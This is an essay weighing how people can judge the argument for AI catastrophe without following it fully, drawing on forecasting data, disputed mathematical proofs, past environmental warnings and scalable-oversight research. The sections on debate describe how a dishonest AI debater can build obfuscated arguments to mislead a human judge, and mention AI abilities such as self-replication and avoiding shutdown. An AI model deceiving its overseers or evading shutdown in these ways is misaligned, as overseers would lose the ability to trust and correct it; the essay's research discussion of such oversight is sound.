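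Breaking out of a test probably does not settle the crux about METR, which concerned different abilities, such as self-replication and avoiding shutdown. Some of the criteria were demanding. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong post thought that meeting one of them would take a team of human engineers if it were applied to the largest models, which run on specialised hardware. Damage alone would not change everyone's estimate either. The explanatory notes to the institute's published data give the example of "Eve", who puts the danger at 3 per cent and gives a 15 per cent chance to a cyberattack that kills or injures at least a hundred people before 2030. If that attack happened, her estimate of the danger would still be 3 per cent.

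Arithmetic also limits how far a sceptic can consistently promise to move. A catastrophe that follows a demonstration can't be more likely, seen from today, than a catastrophe of any kind. So after the demonstration his credence can be no higher than

P(catastrophe) / P(demonstration).

If a sceptic puts the risk at 0.12 per cent and the chance of a demonstration at 20 per cent, seeing the demonstration can raise his estimate of the risk to at most 0.6 per cent. That ceiling rises to 12 per cent only if he gives the demonstration a 1 per cent chance. A sceptic at 0.12 per cent who says that a convincing demonstration would make him very worried must therefore think one is very unlikely. If he had thought something like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was nearly impossible, he ought to raise his estimate a lot. If he had thought it fairly likely, he ought to raise it only a little, which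 would not be stubbornness, though it would disappoint people who hoped an incident would convince him.

Outsiders can't easily check which of these the original sceptics have done. The Institute anonymised the data it released, so a participant's later remarks about AI can't be compared with his 2023 forecast unless he says which one was his. Most of the questions the two groups argued over resolve in 2030. The Institute asks, but doesn't answer, how far people should trust one side about 2100 if it proves right about AI in 2030. When Ezra Karger, the economist who worked on both projects, explained to 80,000 Hours why he wanted the forecasts of experts and of accurate forecasters shown side by side, he said that "they might both be wrong."

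## How past arguments that failed to convince turned out

Nobody will know for a long time whether the sceptics or the concerned experts were closer to the truth about 2100, but many older disputes have been settled. A LessWrong user feared AI doom, mostly because the counter-arguments seemed so poor. To find out how reliable that feeling was, the user asked other readers how often an argument that most people thought ridiculous, but that nobody had answered well, had turned out to be true. The user wanted a probability for Yudkowsky's case, and asked for the outcome of each example to be hidden so they could guess it first.

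One reply listed eight true ideas that had once sounded absurd, including germ theory, evolution and plate tectonics, and eight false ones, including phlogiston, spontaneous generation and cold fusion. Another reader doubted that anyone had ridiculed the first item on the list, the round Earth. The false ideas fit the question even less well. For example, most eighteenth-century chemists believed in phlogiston, a substance they thought burning things gave off, so it was a respectable idea that turned out to be false.

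Other replies gave examples closer to the AI case. Before the first atomic bomb, somebody had to calculate whether it would set fire to the atmosphere. The only good answer to this idea, which most people would have called absurd, was another calculation that hardly anyone except the people building the bomb could check. In 1961 Bertrand Russell argued that nuclear weapons left humanity three possible futures: extinction, barbarism or a world government. One reader could find no counter-arguments from the time, but anyone who had bet on instinct that things would carry on much as before would have won. Another reader mentioned Malthus's argument that population would outgrow the food supply. Before birth rates fell, his critics could say little more than "somehow it will be fine", and so far they have been right.

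The last example counts against Armstrong's test, which treats weak criticism as a sign that an argument is sound. Malthus's critics reached a true conclusion through a poor argument. But people can disagree forever about whether an idea was ridiculous or how well anyone answered it. Mathematics gives a cleaner test, because a proof either works or doesn't, and mathematicians usually find out which eventually.

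### Three proofs

Every whole number greater than 1 is a product of primes in only one way. If mathematicians extend the whole numbers to include the square root of a negative number, factorisation usually stops being unique. With the square root of −5, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). Mathematicians knew nine cases in which factorisation stays unique, and by 1934 they had shown that there could be at most one more. In 1952 Kurt Heegner, who never held a university post, published a proof that there was no tenth.

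Birch (2004), in *Heegner Points*, describes Heegner's paper as "amateurish and rather mystical" in style, and says that nobody tried very hard to understand it. The paper relied on an old textbook by Heinrich Weber that no one knew well enough any more. Critics usually objected that Heegner had assumed an unproved conjecture of Weber's, and mathematicians at a 1963 conference in Colorado reaffirmed that he was wrong. But as Stark (2007) explains in *The Gauss Class-Number Problems*, Heegner had used the conjecture only in other parts of the paper.

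Heegner died in 1965. Alan Baker and Harold Stark soon solved the problem themselves, and Patterson writes in *The life of Kurt Heegner* that mathematicians re-examined Heegner's work and found it sound only after that. Birch first saw the paper in 1966, about 14 years after it was published, having heard that it was wrong. To check it he had to read Weber's book in German, which he could barely manage, but by the end of 1967 he had decided that Heegner was right.

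The experts' refusal was therefore almost no evidence against the proof, because they would have ignored an eccentric paper based on a forgotten book whether it was right or wrong. Their agreement in 1963 added little, since anyone who had checked the objection would have found that it did not apply to the proof.

Louis de Branges, of Purdue University, got a better hearing. In 1984 he claimed to have proved the Bieberbach conjecture, which dates from 1916. It concerns functions that map a disc onto another region without sending two points to the same place. If such a function has the form z + a₂z² + a₃z³ and so on, the conjecture is that the size of each coefficient aₙ is at most n. Mathematicians had until then proved this only as far as a₆.

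There had already been several false proofs, and Purdue News' *Purdue Professor Solves 68-Year-Old Math Problem* (1984) reports that people generally expected this one to contain a subtle error. De Branges had also made a well-known mistake in 1964, which he later said had destroyed his career. But he was due to spend that spring in Leningrad, where a seminar specialised in functions of this kind. For three weeks before he arrived, one of its members, E. G. Emel'ianov, took the others through one of de Branges's earlier papers. They then worked through the proof in five sessions that each ran late into the evening.

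They were convinced, to their surprise. De Branges (1985) writes in *A proof of the Bieberbach conjecture* that Emel'ianov found a version that required no knowledge of functional analysis, the field the ideas had come from, and that two other members accepted it as a proof. FitzGerald and Pommerenke (1985) independently found a similar simplification, which circulated that summer and, according to de Branges, did much to win general acceptance for the proof.

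The mathematicians who expected a mistake were being reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 20 such claims is right, and that a seminar this careful approves 95 per cent of correct proofs and 5 per cent of faulty ones. After it approves:

(1 : 19) × 95/5 = 1 : 1, which is a credence of 50 per cent.

A second, independent check that is equally reliable raises this to 95 per cent. Neither check requires the doubter to follow the proof.

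De Branges's proof also became shorter once people understood it. Zorn (1986), in *The Bieberbach Conjecture*, notes that some of the older proofs for a single coefficient were by then longer and harder than the proof for all coefficients. By about 1990, according to ThatsMaths' *De Branges's Proof of the Bieberbach Conjecture* (2021), the proof was down to four pages, so anyone who had insisted on that length in 1984 would have rejected a correct proof.

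De Branges got less of a hearing in 2004, when he posted a 121-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. *The strange case of Louis de Branges*, in the London Review of Books, found no evidence that any mathematician had read it. Nikolai Nikolski, who had helped to check the earlier proof, said that for that one de Branges had found the only place in the world where people were ready to spend half a year on such a thing. Mathematicians have still not accepted the later proof. Since so few of them studied it, their silence is better evidence that they expected to learn little from it than that any particular step is wrong.

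In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, of Kyoto University, posted four papers claiming to prove the abc conjecture, and years of attention have not settled whether the proof is correct. The conjecture says roughly that if two whole numbers with no common factor are divisible by high powers of primes, their sum usually isn't. The proof depends on a large theory that Mochizuki developed, called inter-universal Teichmüller theory. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days discussing it with him in Kyoto, and concluded that a crucial step fails. They had simplified the argument by treating some objects as identical. Mochizuki replied that those objects must be kept distinct, and that the simplification had destroyed the theory.

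In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, Joshi (2025) argues that a theory of this kind does exist, but that one of the theorems Mochizuki relied on is too weak for the proof. The review journal Inference (2019) contrasts the case with Andrew Wiles's first attempt to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Number theorists could already see that Wiles's work was groundbreaking even though it contained a mistake, but they have not agreed that Mochizuki's is.

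The dispute was still open this year. In *On the Formalization of IUT*, Mochizuki (2026) describes an attempt to rewrite the theory so that a computer can check it. In April the project was early in the first of five stages, and he did not yet think the code was fit for public release. He also complains that mathematicians won't study his papers until they have seen a summary clear enough to give them confidence, while he thinks nobody can properly understand the logic without studying the papers. When he tells them that the disputed part is simple, they answer that nothing so simple could prove the abc conjecture.

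Defenders of the case for AI danger complain about people who want it in two sentences, much as Mochizuki complains about mathematicians who haven't studied his proof. His complaint may be true of many who have ignored him, but it doesn't apply to Scholze and Stix, who studied the argument and named the step they rejected. Their rejection is much better evidence of a flaw than the rejection of Heegner's proof was. It would be better still if Mochizuki accepted their simplified version of his argument as fair, since a flaw in that version may not be a flaw in the original.

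### Four warnings

Warnings about technology and the environment are more like the case for AI danger, because no one can confirm them just by reading carefully. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. They expected the chlorine to destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this for years. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring, and others soon traced the loss to chlorine from these gases. Molina and Rowland were right about the danger, but the worst damage came from reactions on icy clouds, which their argument had not included.

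Warnings about acid rain were only partly right, and the most frightening accounts were wrong. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 review for the European Environment Agency, describe how critics claimed that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests, lakes or health. Congress paid for ten years of research. An official assessment in 1996 found no known harm to most forests, but real damage to some sensitive ones, especially spruce and fir high in the eastern mountains.

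Some resistance to such warnings has little to do with the evidence. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* attributes it to businesses that would bear the short-term costs, and to scientists who wait for very strong proof before they accept that something causes harm. If a company would deny a danger whether or not it was real, its denial is almost no evidence either way.

But people have also been right to resist such warnings. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in a best-selling book that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Terrible famines did occur that decade, but they killed far fewer people, partly because farmers were growing new varieties of wheat and rice that produced far more grain. Ehrlich's reasoning about population and land was easy to follow, but it failed because he underestimated how much farmers could change.

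Another false warning came from a 1998 paper about 12 children, which suggested that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine was linked to autism. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Several large studies found no association, and in 2004 ten of the paper's authors withdrew their support for its findings. The parents who believed the warning had heard a simple story about real children, while the evidence against it was statistical.

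In these four cases, people found out whether the arguments were right by measuring ozone, surveying forests, counting harvests and comparing large groups of children. A longer discussion would probably not have settled the question. Only the earlier steps of the case for AI danger can be tested by observation in time.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Four examples chosen to make two pairs can't show how often warnings are right. Hansen and Tickner were more systematic. They searched books, articles and websites for claims that governments had overreacted to an environmental or health risk, and interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups. They found 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from a few books and other sources, and compared each one with the latest scientific reviews.

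To count as genuine, a false alarm had to meet two conditions. A regulator must have acted to reduce the suspected risk, and later evidence must have given scientists high confidence (at least 67 per cent) that the activity did not pose it. Only four of the 88 qualified:

- In 1971 the American government had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to return.
- In 1976 it set out to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu.
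- In 1977 it required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that people wrongly believed to cause cancer in humans.
- It was slow to allow food companies to kill germs with radiation.

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, including acid rain. The science on another third was still unsettled. The rest included alarms that no regulator had acted on, and cases where critics had considered only one of several dangers.

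The 1976 swine flu alarm was convincing but false. In January of that year, twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey caught a new flu strain that resembled the Spanish flu of 1918, and one died. Officials had reasons to expect an epidemic. New strains tended to appear in small numbers at the end of one winter and return in force the next, and a major epidemic had always followed a new strain. Two theories about how often epidemics recur also suggested that one was due. By March, most members of the government's advisory committee wanted mass vaccination as soon as possible. One member suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the danger was clearer, but according to the minutes, the committee never really discussed this. About 40 million people got the vaccine, and the epidemic never came.

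Hansen and Tickner count a false warning as a false alarm only if regulators acted on it, so their four out of 88, about 5 per cent, doesn't show that warnings are right 95 per cent of the time. They leave out the vaccine scare of 1998, which was a false warning, because no government restricted the vaccine. They leave out an alleged link between coffee and pancreatic cancer for the same reason. The count would be four if people had raised 10,000 warnings, 9,000 of them false, and regulators had wrongly acted on four. It would also be four if people had raised only 500 warnings and all but four were true.

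Requiring high confidence lowers the count of false alarms further, because it is hard to show that something is harmless. The international agency that classifies causes of cancer had put only one substance in its category for things that probably do not cause it. Hansen and Tickner treat mobile phones as an open question because nobody had yet studied their long-term use well enough. That is defensible, but it means many of the open cases could turn out to be false alarms.

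Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with real dangers that governments ignored. Their review cannot establish this by itself, because they did not collect and check the ignored dangers as they did the alleged false alarms. The agency's earlier volume contained only warnings that had been right and gone unheeded. Its editors had invited industry representatives to submit cases of needless precaution, but no suitable ones emerged. The review does show that lists of discredited scares are unreliable, since about a third of the alleged false alarms it examined were real dangers. A sceptic who cites such a list against the case for AI danger should check how many of its entries were false alarms.

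### What a good hearing adds, and what memory leaves out

How people examine an argument matters more than how long they spend on it. The Leningrad seminar needed only five evenings because its members already knew the subject, had prepared, and wanted to find out whether the proof worked. The most useful thing any of them did was to rebuild the proof without its author's special methods, which showed that it did not depend on his way of seeing things. A defender of the case for AI danger could similarly ask an engineer who doubts it to reconstruct a disputed step in her own terms. If she can, her verdict on that step deserves more weight than the reactions of a hundred people who have sat through a lecture.

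Even so, a hearing as good as the Leningrad sessions would settle less about AI than they did about the Bieberbach conjecture, because the case for AI danger relies on forecasts as well as logic. That is one reason not to expect the same result from the eight weeks of argument in 2023.

The LessWrong questioner's percentage cannot come from examples that people remember. Suppose that 1,000 arguments were once widely ridiculed and that 20 of them were true. Historians write about all 20, because neglected geniuses make good stories, but about only 20 of the 980 false ones. Half of the famous cases would then be true, although only 2 per cent of all the arguments were. The famous cases would be split the same way if 300 of the 1,000 had been true and historians had written about 20 of each kind. The eight true ideas and eight false ones on LessWrong are therefore no reason to give a ridiculed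 argument a 50 per cent chance of being true.

A sceptic who remembers only failed predictions of doom makes the opposite mistake. Warnings of extinction are also a special case because, as one reader of the thread pointed out, nobody would be left to record one that came true. Another reader replied that this doesn't defend Russell's argument, which also allowed for survivors living in barbarism or under a world government, since people today live under neither. When a warning includes outcomes that people would survive, the survivors can check whether those outcomes happened.

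To find out how often such warnings are right, someone would have to record each one when it was made and note how well critics had answered it. They would then have to track every warning, including the dull ones that everyone else forgot, until its outcome was known.

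## How to judge an argument one cannot follow in full

Nobody has kept such a record, so a listener who can't follow the whole case for AI danger can't reliably tell how often similar warnings come true. She can still decide whom to trust, check part of the argument herself, watch two experts attack each other's reasoning, or, for some kinds of argument, have a computer check every step.

### Good reasons to think that somebody has good reasons

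People believe far more than they could ever check. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig lists some of his own unchecked beliefs, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. He argues that such beliefs can be rational. If Anna has good reasons to believe something, and Ben has good reasons to believe that she does, then Ben has good reasons to believe it too, even if he could never understand Anna's reasons. If such beliefs were irrational, he points out, the more a society knew, the less rational its members' beliefs would be.

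Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors. Making the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. One group of 40 people then spent about 60 person-years analysing roughly a third of the data. Many of the authors could not have said how the team arrived at a particular number in the paper.

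Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A layperson may raise objections, but he has to let the expert decide whether they are any good, even if they still seem good to him afterwards. On this view, a layperson who had found the right expert could believe the case for AI danger without hearing it, so its length is no obstacle.

Hardwig allowed that a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. He also conceded that when experts disagree, the layperson has no method for choosing between them, and must either suspend belief or choose on some basis that isn't rational. Experts on AI danger disagree enormously, so a layperson can't use Hardwig's advice to decide which of them to believe.

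Hardwig defines an expert as someone who has inquired into a question at length and systematically. Many AI engineers would not meet that definition on the question of catastrophe, since most of the professionals in Field's survey had at most heard of instrumental convergence. But many of the people who have studied the danger for years took it up because it already worried them, so a listener who counted only their opinions would largely determine her answer by her choice of experts.

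### Five ways to choose between experts

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, was more hopeful than Hardwig. He listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson might have for trusting one expert over another:

- the arguments each gives, and how each answers the other's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what third parties think of their competence, including any qualifications
- their interests and biases
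- their track records

A layperson usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but she can observe how experts perform in a debate. If one expert answers every point the other raises, and the other never answers hers, the first probably knows more. Goldman calls this indirect justification, because the listener infers expertise from the performance, and then infers from that expertise that the conclusion is true. Armstrong's test, which looks at how badly critics have done, relies on a similar inference. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor guide, since a well-coached witness can give them too. In the AI dispute, one side has also had much more practice. The listener would learn more by asking the critic afterwards whether the reply dealt with his point.

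Experts who agree may not be independent, any more than the ten sceptics who shared an objection were. Goldman's extreme case is a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes. He proves that they add nothing, and that the same is true of a less slavish follower, provided she is as likely to follow when the guru is wrong as when he is right. Say that a listener gives the danger a 10 per cent chance, and that Anna, an expert, would come to believe in it 60 per cent of the time if it were real and 20 per cent of the time if it weren't. Anna does believe in it:

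(1 : 9) × 60/20 = 3 : 9, which is a credence of 25 per cent.

Ben adopts Anna's opinions 80 per cent of the time, whether or not they are true. His agreement has a likelihood ratio of 80/80, or 1, and the listener stays at 25 per cent. If Ben instead looks for flaws that Anna missed, he might end up agreeing 80 per cent of the time when she is right and 40 per cent of the time when she is wrong:

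(3 : 9) × 80/40 = 6 : 9, which is a credence of 40 per cent.

The listener therefore needs to know how Ben came to agree. Some evidence suggests that people who work on AI danger don't merely repeat one another. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* records that Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, expected the problem to be easier than MIRI did, and saw at least a one-in-three chance of solving it on paper in advance. Someone who rejects part of MIRI's reasoning and still thinks the problem is worth his career is more like the second Ben. But his claim is milder than MIRI's, so a listener can't treat them as endorsing the same probability.

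Qualifications help less with AI than with medicine. Goldman treats them as a kind of agreement, because examiners pass students who have mastered the methods and facts they accept. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that its holder can train a model. But there is no comparable body of settled fact about how a far more capable AI would behave, so examiners cannot test anyone's knowledge of it in the same way.

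Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs to show how much interests can matter. It found that 38 per cent of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Some of that gap may exist because companies chose to study their more promising drugs, but few readers would ignore it. In the AI dispute, a company that sells AI has a reason to play down the danger, and an institute that raises money to prevent a catastrophe has a reason to exaggerate it. Goldman accepts that looking at interests helps a layperson little when both experts have compromising ones. He worries more about a bias shared by a whole field, such as overstating results to win grants, because the colleagues a layperson might consult would have it too.

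Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Few people in 2000 could have said whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. Somebody who keeps getting such questions right must know something other people don't, and a layperson can see this without learning any astronomy.

Some forecasts about AI have been tested in this way, and both the superforecasters and the specialists in the 2022 tournament did badly on them. Even a forecaster who had done well would have shown only that she understood how fast AI improves, which doesn't guarantee good judgement about whether an AI would try to take power. The questions that resolve in 2030 will help only with the earlier steps of the basic case.

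### Checking one thing out of two

The other way to settle a dispute between experts is to judge the issue oneself. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes this as extremely unpromising, because the experts have the advantage of training. A listener may still have time to check one part of an argument properly. She then has to decide how good that part must be before she accepts the rest.

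*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) works out, for a simple model, how a listener should judge a case he can check only in part. In one of its examples, an employer wants to hire a man only if he did well enough, on average, in his last two jobs, but has time to interview only one of his former bosses. In the model, a case has two aspects, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and it deserves acceptance if the two values add up to at least 1. The speaker knows both values and wants the case accepted whatever they are. The listener can check only one of them.

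If the listener ignores what the speaker tells her, her best rule is to check one aspect and accept if its value is at least 1/2. She will be wrong a quarter of the time. She does better if she lets the speaker choose the aspect and requires a value above 1/2, because he will show her his stronger one.

Let the threshold t be between 1/2 and 1. The listener accepts if either aspect is at least t. She can make two kinds of mistake. If we plot every possible case as a point in a square with sides of length 1, each kind of mistake forms a simple shape.

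She rejects a good case when both aspects are below t but add up to at least 1. Those points form a right-angled triangle whose two short sides have length 2t − 1, so its area is (2t − 1)²/2.

She accepts a bad case when one aspect is at least t but the total is below 1. Those points form two triangles, one for each aspect, with short sides of length 1 − t. Their combined area is (1 − t)².

The chance of a mistake is therefore

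(2t − 1)²/2 + (1 − t)².

Raising t increases the first term and reduces the second. Their sum changes at a rate of 2(2t − 1) − 2(1 − t) = 6t − 4, which is zero when t = 2/3. At that threshold she rejects a good case 1/18 of the time and accepts a bad one 1/9 of the time, so she is wrong 1/6 of the time.

Glazer and Rubinstein also prove that no rule, even one that tosses coins, can have a lower chance of a mistake than 1/6. Suppose a good case has values of (0.6, 0.6) and two bad cases have values of (0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.6). Each bad case shares one value with the good one. The speakers with the bad cases can tell the listener whatever the speaker with the good case tells her. Whichever aspect she then checks, one of the bad cases will pass if the good one does. The chances of a mistake over the three cases must therefore add up to at least 1. The 2/3 rule goes wrong in a region with a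 total area of 1/6, and each case in that region belongs to a separate trio of this kind, so every other rule must make at least as many mistakes.

This treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. Suppose instead that rejecting a good case costs ten times as much as accepting a bad one. Glazer and Rubinstein allow for unequal costs in their general theory but don't work out this example. Among rules with a single threshold, the listener now wants to minimise

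10 × (2t − 1)²/2 + (1 − t)².

This changes at a rate of 42t − 22, which is zero at t = 11/21, so the best threshold is about 0.52. If the losses are swapped, the same calculation gives 11/12.

| Threshold | Good cases rejected | Bad cases accepted | Cost per 100 cases if a wrongful rejection counts as ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0% | 25% | 25 |
| 11/21 | 0.1% | 22.7% | 23.8 |
| 2/3 | 5.6% | 11.1% | 66.7 |
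| 11/12 | 34.7% | 0.7% | 348 |

Two listeners can see the same evidence, reason equally well, and still disagree about whether to accept the case, because one is more afraid of ignoring a real danger and the other of believing in a false one. The first listener will accept the case at a lower probability, but that doesn't make the case any more probable.

In this model a strong aspect can make up for a weak one, but the premises of the basic case for AI danger can't make up for one another. Suppose a case has two premises, each with an independent even chance of being sound, and deserves acceptance only if both are. A listener checks one premise and accepts the case if that premise is sound. If she lets the speaker pick the premise, she will be wrong half the time, because he can hide an unsound one. If she picks it herself, she will be wrong a quarter of the time. She would do just as well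 by rejecting every case unheard, since only a quarter of them deserve acceptance. Checking a premise of her own choice is better when wrongful rejections do more harm than wrongful acceptances. In a hundred cases, she would on average wrongly reject 25 by rejecting everything, or wrongly accept 25 by checking, so if a wrongful rejection is ten times as harmful, rejecting everything does ten times as much harm.

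A sceptic with one free afternoon should therefore spend it on a premise other than the one a defender most wants to show him. With Carlsmith's argument, he could look into whether safe systems will be much harder to build, which Carlsmith thinks 40 per cent likely, rather than the incentives to build powerful AI, which Carlsmith puts at 80 per cent. But the model assumes that whoever checks an aspect discovers its true value, and an afternoon's reading will not establish how hard it will be to make AI safe.

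### Two experts and a judge who can't keep up

Checking is more effective if someone who understands the argument points out its weakest step. Computer scientists have studied how to arrange this because they expect to have to judge the work of AI systems that know more than they do. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. One breaks its claim into smaller claims, the other picks one to attack, and they repeat this until they reach a claim the judge can settle.

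*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes a long piece of software. Its opponent says that one function returns the wrong value. The first AI goes through the function line by line, and the opponent objects to a single line that relies on a standard library. They end up disagreeing only about which version of the library the company uses, and the judge can look that up without reading the rest of the code. If every claim splits into two and the debaters go down 20 levels, the full argument contains about a million of the smallest claims, but the judge has to examine only one.

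This works only if the opponent knows where to attack. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes what happened when people debated physics questions under rules of this kind. Barnes and Christiano found ways to deal with several dishonest tactics. For example, a debater could exploit an ambiguous statement by deciding later what it had meant, so they proposed letting the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that didn't know how the argument had continued. They could not fix what they called the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither side could find. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was wrong, but could say only that any given step had a small chance of being the bad one.

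Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test proves that it is the product of smaller numbers, but nobody has managed to find them. A dishonest debater can deny that they exist by choosing some number X and claiming that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but to say which, the honest debater would have to find a factor. Barnes and Christiano don't think a judge would be fooled, because the honest debater could explain that it is easy to test whether a number has factors and hard to find them. In the physics debates they saw no such difference between the honest arguments and the dishonest ones.

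An honest argument can also have many steps that must all hold, and its opponent can claim that there is a mistake somewhere. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the judge has time to check 20 at random. If a single bad step is enough to ruin the argument, and there is one, she has a 2 per cent chance of finding it. If it takes at least 100 bad steps to make the conclusion false, she has about an 88 per cent chance of finding a bad step when the conclusion is false. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust a long argument if she has time to search it properly, or if only many mistakes together could overturn it.

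In the dispute about AI danger, a sceptic who says "there must be a mistake in there somewhere" may be right and still be unable to find it. Critics of Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture at least named the step they rejected, which gave other people something to check. A defender who replies that nobody has found a mistake is giving good evidence only if somebody would have found one had it existed, as the Leningrad seminar probably would have when it checked de Branges's proof of the Bieberbach conjecture.

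Barnes and Christiano also suggest why an expert may be right but unable to prove it to an outsider. They think experts can justifiably be 90 per cent confident of many more things than they could demonstrate to that level of confidence in steps a layperson could verify. An expert may rely on concepts that years of experience have taught her to trust, and an argument without those concepts could be far longer and quite unlike the reasoning that convinced her. This supports defenders who say they can't summarise their reasons, but it gives their listeners no way to tell them apart from people who are confidently wrong.

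### Putting a probability on every step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only says how probable each one is. The prover must then pick an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither side can find anything wrong, the estimator wins.

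In the factoring example, the estimator could give each claim a 50 per cent chance. The prover doesn't know which claim is false, so it can't reliably say which estimate is wrong or in which direction, and two claims with even chances are far from enough to support its conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing power than the prover has. An honest prover can always win too, but only if it can break its claim into smaller, solvable claims that support it stably, which roughly means that small changes in their probabilities don't make a large difference to the probability of the main claim.

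An argument that depends on ten independent steps, all of them necessary, is unstable. If the estimator lowers the probability of each step from 99 per cent to 95, the chance that they are all true falls from 90 per cent to 60. An argument with five independent reasons, any one of which would be enough, is much more stable. Lowering the probability of each reason from 60 per cent to 50 lowers that of the conclusion only from 99 per cent to 97. The new rules reject some correct arguments because they provide no way to distinguish them from false arguments that are equally unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it reasonable to be suspicious of an argument that depends on very precise judgements about many vague claims.

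By this standard, Carlsmith's six premises are a weak argument for any exact figure, since modest changes to two of them double the answer. But rejecting an argument is the safe choice only when it concludes that something is safe to do, such as running a piece of code. When an argument concludes that something is dangerous, rejecting it may mean doing the dangerous thing. The long argument that companies will keep AI under control is as sensitive to small changes as Carlsmith's, so a listener who rejects one for that reason ought to reject the other.

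The result is a theorem about idealised debaters. It assumes that people answer the smallest questions correctly, that the problem can be broken into such questions, and that training leads both AI systems to play well. Researchers have run simpler debates between language models, mostly with other language models as judges, and found some signs that debate makes the judge more accurate. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main result wrong, and three of the six people now credited on the paper found and corrected the mistake.

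### Letting a computer check the steps

In mathematics, a computer can find the bad step in an argument, so readers don't have to rely on a debater to find it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a mathematician writes out every step and a computer checks that each one follows from those before it. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

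OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a smaller release in August, gave solutions to ten problems that had each been open for at least a decade. The manuscript is 249 pages long. Lean provisionally accepts the word "sorry" in place of a missing step in a proof, but Quartz (2026) reported that these proofs contained no such gaps. OpenAI takes responsibility for their correctness, but anyone with a computer can run the Lean check without trusting OpenAI.

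In February 2026 OpenAI ran a model on ten research-level problems set by specialists, and remarked in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review. If a proof is written in Lean, a computer can check it instead. A reader still has to make sure that the theorem in the code is the one the title promises, because with a wrong definition the code may correctly prove something else. But the statement of a theorem is usually far shorter than its proof.

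People can use a machine to verify a proof that nobody has summarised and hardly anyone has read. Hume worried that each addition in a long sum brings another chance of a slip, but this matters little when a machine checks them all. Unreported failures also matter much less, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on how many attempts failed before it. In *1st August 2026*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI had not said how many problems its model had tried and failed to solve. That omission would be serious for forecasts, since someone who makes a thousand and publishes only the ten that came true has shown nothing.

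Writing out the case for AI danger in Lean could help somewhat, because a defender would have to define "intelligence" once and keep to that definition. The proof would then fail if it relied on the change of meaning that Müller and Cannon found in the two-line version.

But a proof starts from premises, and Lean can't test a premise about the world. An engineer could use it to prove that a bridge will carry a given load if the steel is as strong as the supplier claims, but somebody would still have to test the steel. Lean would confirm that Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to about 5 per cent. It would also confirm a sceptic's answer of about 0.5 per cent if he replaced the 40 per cent for the difficulty of building safe systems with 4 per cent.

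The committee that recommended the 1976 swine flu vaccinations could have had a one-line proof that Lean would have accepted. If a major epidemic always follows a new strain, and this was a new strain, then a major epidemic would follow.

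## How much caution to take before the argument is settled

The flu committee had to decide before anyone could test its premise, and governments and companies have to decide about AI on the same terms. They can start from a simple rule, which is to take a measure if

probability of catastrophe × loss × share of the risk removed > cost of the measure,

with the loss and the cost in the same units. American judges use a close relative of this rule, as the law professor Eric Johnson (2009) explains in *The Black Hole Case*. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand had to consider whether a careful shipping company would keep somebody aboard a moored barge. He suggested that an owner should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage. He left out the share of the risk removed, which makes no difference if the precaution is certain to prevent the accident.

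Suppose a measure costs 1 unit and removes a tenth of the risk. The table shows what it is worth to a sceptic who puts the danger at 0.12 per cent and to a concerned expert who puts it at 20 per cent. These were the two groups' median estimates after they had argued for eight weeks in 2023.

| | If the loss is 1,000 | If the loss is 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic (0.12%) | 0.12, so he refuses | 12, so he accepts |
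| Concerned expert (20%) | 20, so she accepts | 2,000, so she accepts |

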